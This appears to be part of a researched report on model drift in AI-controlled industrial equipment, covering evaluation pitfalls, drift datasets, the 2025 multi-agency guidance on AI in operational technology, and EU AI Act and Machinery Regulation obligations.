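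The model's 30-day forecasts were right 82% of the time on the test machines. A fault followed in 27% of cases, so always predicting "no fault" would have been right about 73% of the time, but it would have identified none of the faults. The model identified about 80% of the cases in which a fault followed. These results are reasonable evidence that the model transfers to new machines of the same type within the same group of factories.

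This evidence is weaker than the number of predictions suggests. The model makes a new forecast every hour from the previous 30 days of data, so consecutive forecasts share 719 of their 720 hours. The paper gives a narrow 95% interval for its main ranking score, from 0.819 to 0.821, but the calculation treats the forecasts as independent. If accuracy varied between machines with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average over 15 machines would have a standard error of 2.6 points.

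The study does not test transfer to a new factory, because machines from all nine factories contributed to the training data. It also provides little evidence about transfer over time. The researchers divided the data by machine and not by date, so the training and test records come from the same two years. If all the factories had changed lubricant in 2025, for example, the model would already have learned from the change. Poland and colleagues state both limits. They also note that one of the model's internal warning signals can respond to sensor drift or a new material as well as to wear.

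### What the public data contain

Companies rarely publish production data. *A Method to Benchmark High-Dimensional Process Drift Detection* (Wolf and Windisch, 2024) attributes this partly to a fear of revealing information to competitors. The nine-factory records and the steelworks' pump data are both confidential.

Bosch is an exception. It has released vibration recordings from three computer-controlled milling machines, covering 15 machining operations over more than two years, up to August 2021. Each recording is labelled good or bad, but the dataset doesn't show when a machine began to drift.

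The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant that two engineers published in 1993, and researchers still use it widely to test fault detectors. In the most common dataset, each test run lasts 48 hours and the fault begins eight hours in. One standard fault is a slow drift in reaction speed.

Wolf and Windisch instead generate *process curves*, each of which records one operation, such as the force of a press as it moves. They choose a few points, such as the peak, and calculate a curve that passes through them. Moving the peak slightly from one curve to the next creates drift with a known start and end. Their three datasets contain one, two and three periods of drift. None of the detectors they tested could recover the drift periods in the third dataset, where only about one curve in a thousand was drifting.

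The rolling-mill and wafer data are newer releases. Samsung's raw sensor signals remain secret, so Choi and colleagues published anonymised features calculated from them.

| Dataset | Length | Source of the change | Start labelled? | Did a controller act on the readings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch milling | More than two years, three machines | Real | No | No |
| Tennessee Eastman | 48 hours per test run | Injected in a simulator | Yes | Yes, ordinary feedback control |
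| Wolf and Windisch | 10,000, 10,000 and 30,000 curves | Injected in synthetic curves | Yes, and the end | No |
| Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues | 10,000 samples | Injected in a simulator | Yes | None reported |
| Choi and colleagues | 899 and 5,798 wafers over several months | Real | No | None reported |

The datasets with real drift do not show when it began, so researchers cannot use them to measure detection delay. The datasets that label the start of drift come from simulators or formulas, and their drift may be simpler than real wear.

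Of the five datasets, only Tennessee Eastman shows how a controller can hide a fault. In one of its standard faults, the reactor's cooling water suddenly becomes warmer. The controller lets in more water and the reactor soon returns to its normal temperature, but the flow of cooling water stays higher. A detector that monitored only the temperature would register just a brief disturbance. This controller follows fixed rules, however, and none of the datasets shows what happens when a learned policy acts on a model that has become wrong.

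### Why random splits overstate accuracy

As with the gas sensors, a random split lets a model train on readings from the same period as the test readings. Suppose the features that a machine etches widen by 0.1 nanometres a week for 40 weeks, and a model predicts the feature width on each wafer by copying the width from the most similar wafer in its training data. With a random split, the two wafers can come from the same week, so the drift adds almost no error. If the model trains only on the first 20 weeks, its prediction will be 2 nanometres too small by week 40.

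Overlapping data make the problem worse. If researchers split one machine's data into 30-day windows starting an hour apart and randomly assigned 80% of them to training, 96% of the test windows would share all but one hour with a training window. Poland and colleagues avoided this by keeping all the data from each machine in the same set.

In Jourdan's second milling study, eight models learned to predict whether a milled feature would be within tolerance. They averaged 94% accuracy on a shuffled test set from the same period as their training data, but 52% on parts that the same machine made about a year and a half later under the same experimental design. Since 79% of the later parts were good, approving every part would have been more accurate than any of the eight models. Three models scored between 22 and 27%, roughly the accuracy of rejecting every part. Jourdan could not trace the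 decline to a single cause, but suggests wear, ageing and the change of season as possible causes.

The researchers shuffled the data because they had introduced the types of defect one after another, and a split by date would have left some types out of the training data. In such cases, a second round of data collection, like the one Jourdan used, is a better test than any split of the data from the first.

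Splitting the data by date can still mislead if the test period is too short. On the first wafer dataset, the fixed model's error was only 4% higher than GRAPE's in the early test. A factory that stopped testing at that point might reasonably have chosen the simpler fixed model. In the final test, the fixed model's error was more than seven times its earlier level.

Researchers must also account for time when they score a detector. In one of Wolf and Windisch's datasets, a detector that guessed at random scored highest on a common measure that ignores the order of the curves, but ranked near the bottom on one that checks whether the alarms form a continuous block over the period of drift.

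To estimate how a model will perform next year on a machine it has never monitored, researchers need to keep all data from some machines out of training and test on those machines' latest months. They also need a gap between the training and test periods at least as long as the model's input window, so that no reading appears in both.

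## The 2025 government guidance on AI in industrial control, and the law around it

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) names drifting process models as a risk of using AI to run physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is voluntary and is for companies that run critical infrastructure, such as dams and water-treatment works. The EU has binding rules on some of the same systems, but most of those rules do not apply yet.

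### How the agencies define drift

The agencies describe model drift as a loss of accuracy over time, caused by data that the training set did not represent. They add that changes to a production process can also affect the model's performance. The harms they list include lost productivity, reduced safety and reduced plant availability.

The main definition describes input drift, so it fits a cooling controller in a record heatwave better than the fouled reactor, whose inputs looked normal. It leaves out sensor drift, although the agencies discuss poor sensor data under a separate heading. An operator who took the definition literally and watched only for unfamiliar data could miss both fouling and a faulty thermometer.

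### Which AI belongs at which level

The agencies sort uses of AI with the Purdue model, a common way of dividing a plant's equipment and computers into levels.

| Level | What it contains | Uses of AI in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
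| 2 | Control systems for one process or line | Warning operators of early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide systems | Predicting maintenance, advising operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Improving workflows, analysing plant data |

According to the 2025 guidance, predictive models are likely to be used at levels 0 to 3 and large language models (LLMs) at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. None of its examples closely matches the policy at Yokkaichi, which moves two valves without human approval for each move. The guidance advises caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice, and recommends limiting such control when no person is involved in the decisions.

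The agencies' strongest warning is about LLMs, which can invent plausible but false information. They write that AI of this kind "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, but they do not define a safety decision. Shutting down a reactor is clearly one. An LLM agent that orders spare parts would work at the business level, where the agencies expect LLMs to be used, but a shortage of level transmitters can also make a plant unsafe.

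### Testing, monitoring and failsafes

Section 3.3 recommends testing in stages. A company starts with rough simulations, which allow quick changes, then moves to realistic equipment outside production, including tests that connect real hardware to a simulation. It should test the AI in the working plant only after these stages. The section does not explain how to check that the simulation resembles the plant. An AI that exploits an error in a simulator could pass every stage that relies on that simulator.

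Under Section 4.1, companies should list every AI component and whatever depends on it, record inputs and outputs, and set safe operating limits that would reveal drift. Staff should also know the ratio of false alarms to real faults. This is good advice because false alarms can far outnumber real ones in a plant that rarely drifts.

The worked example in section 4.1 is weaker. It describes a model that predicts how much downtime a machine will need, and a statistical check that looks for outliers in those predictions. Suppose the model predicts 10 hours a month, but the machine needs 14 because of wear that the model's inputs don't reflect. The predictions stay at 10, so the check finds nothing. Comparing them with the actual downtime would reveal the error.

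The agencies also suggest that a company can shift its software safety thresholds from fixed set points to anomaly detection as its processes mature. An anomaly detector that adapts to recent data may come to treat a failing machine as normal, so adding one alongside the fixed set points is safer than replacing them. The agencies also recommend that companies keep updating models with new plant data. In the reactor with the faulty thermometer, this would teach the model the thermometer's error. The agencies separately advise training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors, and a company could require that check before every update.

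Under Section 4.2, which covers failsafes, companies should plan how to bypass or replace the AI, add its possible failures to their existing safety procedures, and make sure a failure does not disrupt critical operations. Under Section 3.4, they should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI control. The two sections leave several decisions to the operator.

| What the agencies recommend | What the operator has to decide |
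|---|---|
| Staged testing | How closely the simulator must match the plant, and how many tests are enough |
| Safe limits that reveal drift | Which quantities to monitor, and how far they may move |
| Anomaly detection | How soon after drift begins the alarm must sound |
| Rare false alarms | How many a day are acceptable |
| A threshold for returning to non-AI control | The threshold, and whether the backup may use the same sensors |
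| Human oversight and clear roles | Who on each shift may stop the AI, and who may restart it |

The agencies recommend contracts that give the operator, not the supplier, control over switching AI features off. Such a contract could still leave a night-shift worker unable to stop the AI without calling a manager.

Some of these gaps are unavoidable, because no single set of numbers could suit both a dam and a traffic system. But the agencies never mention detection delay, and operators could work out an acceptable delay for their own plants. Suppose a reactor has a limit of 100°C and a controller that holds the displayed temperature at 96°C. If the thermometer's reading falls a further 0.1°C below the true temperature each day, the reactor will reach its limit after 40 days. A monthly check against an independent thermometer would find the error in time, but if checks were three months apart,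 the reactor could be at about 105°C by the next one.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets binding requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed those requirements, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. In December 2026 the main dates are:

| Rules | Application date |
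|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act requirements for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

The robustness rule in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Unlike the agencies' definition of drift, the rule does not depend on the cause, so it should cover fouling as well as unfamiliar data. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but the article sets no minimum. Systems that continue to learn must also limit the risk that biased outputs will affect their future inputs, which could apply to a controller that retrains on the results of its own actions. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the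 EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

The monitoring rule, in the European Commission's *Article 72*, requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Some of the data may come from the companies that use the system. This makes looking for drift a legal duty, whereas the 2025 guidance only recommends it, but the article does not specify how often providers must check or how quickly they must detect a problem. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

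Both duties apply only to high-risk systems. In critical infrastructure, these are AI systems used as a "safety component" in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An AI controller for a distillation column in a chemical plant is outside this category, but it could still be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment.

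The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. According to the legal text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The supplier of an AI system that saves fuel at a district-heating plant might argue that a failure would endanger nobody, because a separate trip shuts the boiler down at high pressure. If regulators accept that argument, the supplier has no duty under Article 72 to look for drift, even though the argument depends on the trip working.

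The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples based on guidelines that are still in draft. AI that adjusts traffic lights or acts as a pressure sensor in a water system is high-risk. AI that predicts maintenance needs for a gas pipeline is not, because the existing safety systems work independently of it. The Commission also excludes AI that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid because it sees no direct link between the forecast and the potential harm, though it acknowledges that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability. This exclusion leaves out a risk, because a drifting forecast can do harm through the decisions people base on it.

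A high-risk system put into service before the rules apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Fouling and wear change the plant but not the AI's design, so a controller installed in 2026 could drift for years without coming under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

### Machines with "self-evolving behaviour"

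The EU's Machinery Regulation will apply to new machines from 20 January 2027, and the Omnibus did not change that date. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The same category includes machines with such systems built in, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*.

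The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour, as far as it is foreseeable at the time of sale. IBF Solutions, which advises on machine safety, quotes this requirement. It covers a robot designed to adjust its grip as it learns, but it covers drift less well, because worn gripper pads can make a fixed policy unsafe even though its behaviour has not evolved. Manufacturers must already consider wear as an ordinary hazard, but they may overlook its effect on a learned model.

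The regulation also gives no explicit technical definition of "self-evolving", according to Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, which suggests that the term may cover more than many technologists assume. If it covered only systems that keep learning after sale, a manufacturer could avoid the outside assessment by freezing the model, even though freezing it would not prevent drift.

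Before the Omnibus, a high-risk safety component in a machine would have come under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's full requirements. The Omnibus removed most of this overlap. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including post-market monitoring and incident reporting. Trade unions objected, and industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, says the move is more than a technical adjustment. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) interprets the stated aim as reorganising the obligations without removing them, but adds that their effect will depend on the rules the Commission writes.

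The clearest drawback for managing drift so far is delay. The original AI Act would have required monitoring of these components from August 2027, but the replacement rules may not apply until August 2028.

### Functional safety standards

Functional safety standards control software changes more strictly. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, engineers who change software must analyse how the change could affect safety, return to the relevant stage of development and repeat the necessary checks. A shutdown system that retrained itself overnight could not follow this procedure. The 2010 edition also recommends against using AI to correct faults at the top three of its four safety levels.

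Freezing the model satisfies the change procedure but does not keep it accurate. According to another Intertek (2025) article, two related machinery standards, ISO 13849 and IEC 62061, call for behaviour that is defined, traceable and repeatable. A frozen neural network can be perfectly repeatable, so if a change in the plant makes its output for a given input wrong, it will keep giving that output.

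ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, deals directly with AI and functional safety. It classifies AI partly by whether it carries out a safety function, helps engineers develop one, affects one indirectly, or has no influence on one because engineers have kept the two separate. It also classifies AI by whether existing standards can cover it, additional methods are needed, or no adequate methods are known. The report offers guidance and sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a more formal successor, TS 22440.

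The policy at Yokkaichi probably affects safety indirectly, because separate interlocks remain active, but indirect effects can still be large. Suppose a high-temperature trip fails once in every 200 times the plant needs it. If the plant needs the trip once in ten years, an accident should happen about once in 2,000 years. If a drifting controller pushes the plant to its limit once a year, an accident should happen about once in 200 years, even though the trip is as reliable as before. The risk is higher still if the controller and the trip share a faulty thermometer.

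IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, calls for companies to compare how often they need a safety function with how often the designers assumed they would. A rise in the actual frequency could reveal drift that the AI's own monitoring has missed.

### Accidents, and what reporting would miss

Out-of-date calibration data contributed to deaths at Texas City, a well-documented case that involved no AI. The published accounts of AI control at Yokkaichi, Fadhili, and Google's and Meta's data centres describe no injuries from drift. This is only weak evidence that drift has done no harm, because the companies that built or used these systems wrote most of the accounts and could choose what to publish.

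The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident once they establish that the AI caused it, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident, according to the law firm CMS. The European Commission's *Recital 155* describes serious incidents as those that cause death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights. If a drifting controller overheats a reactor and an interlock stops it in time, the provider probably won't have to report it. An accident involving a controller that its supplier has classified as mere optimisation may also go unreported under the Act, though workplace-safety law may still require a report.

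Even a reported accident may not be recorded as drift. Suppose the reactor with the faulty thermometer overheats and a seal bursts. Investigators would probably, and correctly, name the thermometer as the cause. But they might not report that the optimiser had raised the feed in response to the false reading. A search of accident reports for "AI" or "model drift" would then miss this one.

To work out how the optimiser contributed, investigators would need the readings, the model's uncorrected predictions, the commands it sent and the thermometer's calibration history. The 2025 guidance recommends logging inputs and outputs with their times, which would supply some of this. If the software retrained its model every day, they would also need the version that was running when the seal burst. A later version might have learned the thermometer's error, in which case its predictions would match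 the faulty readings.
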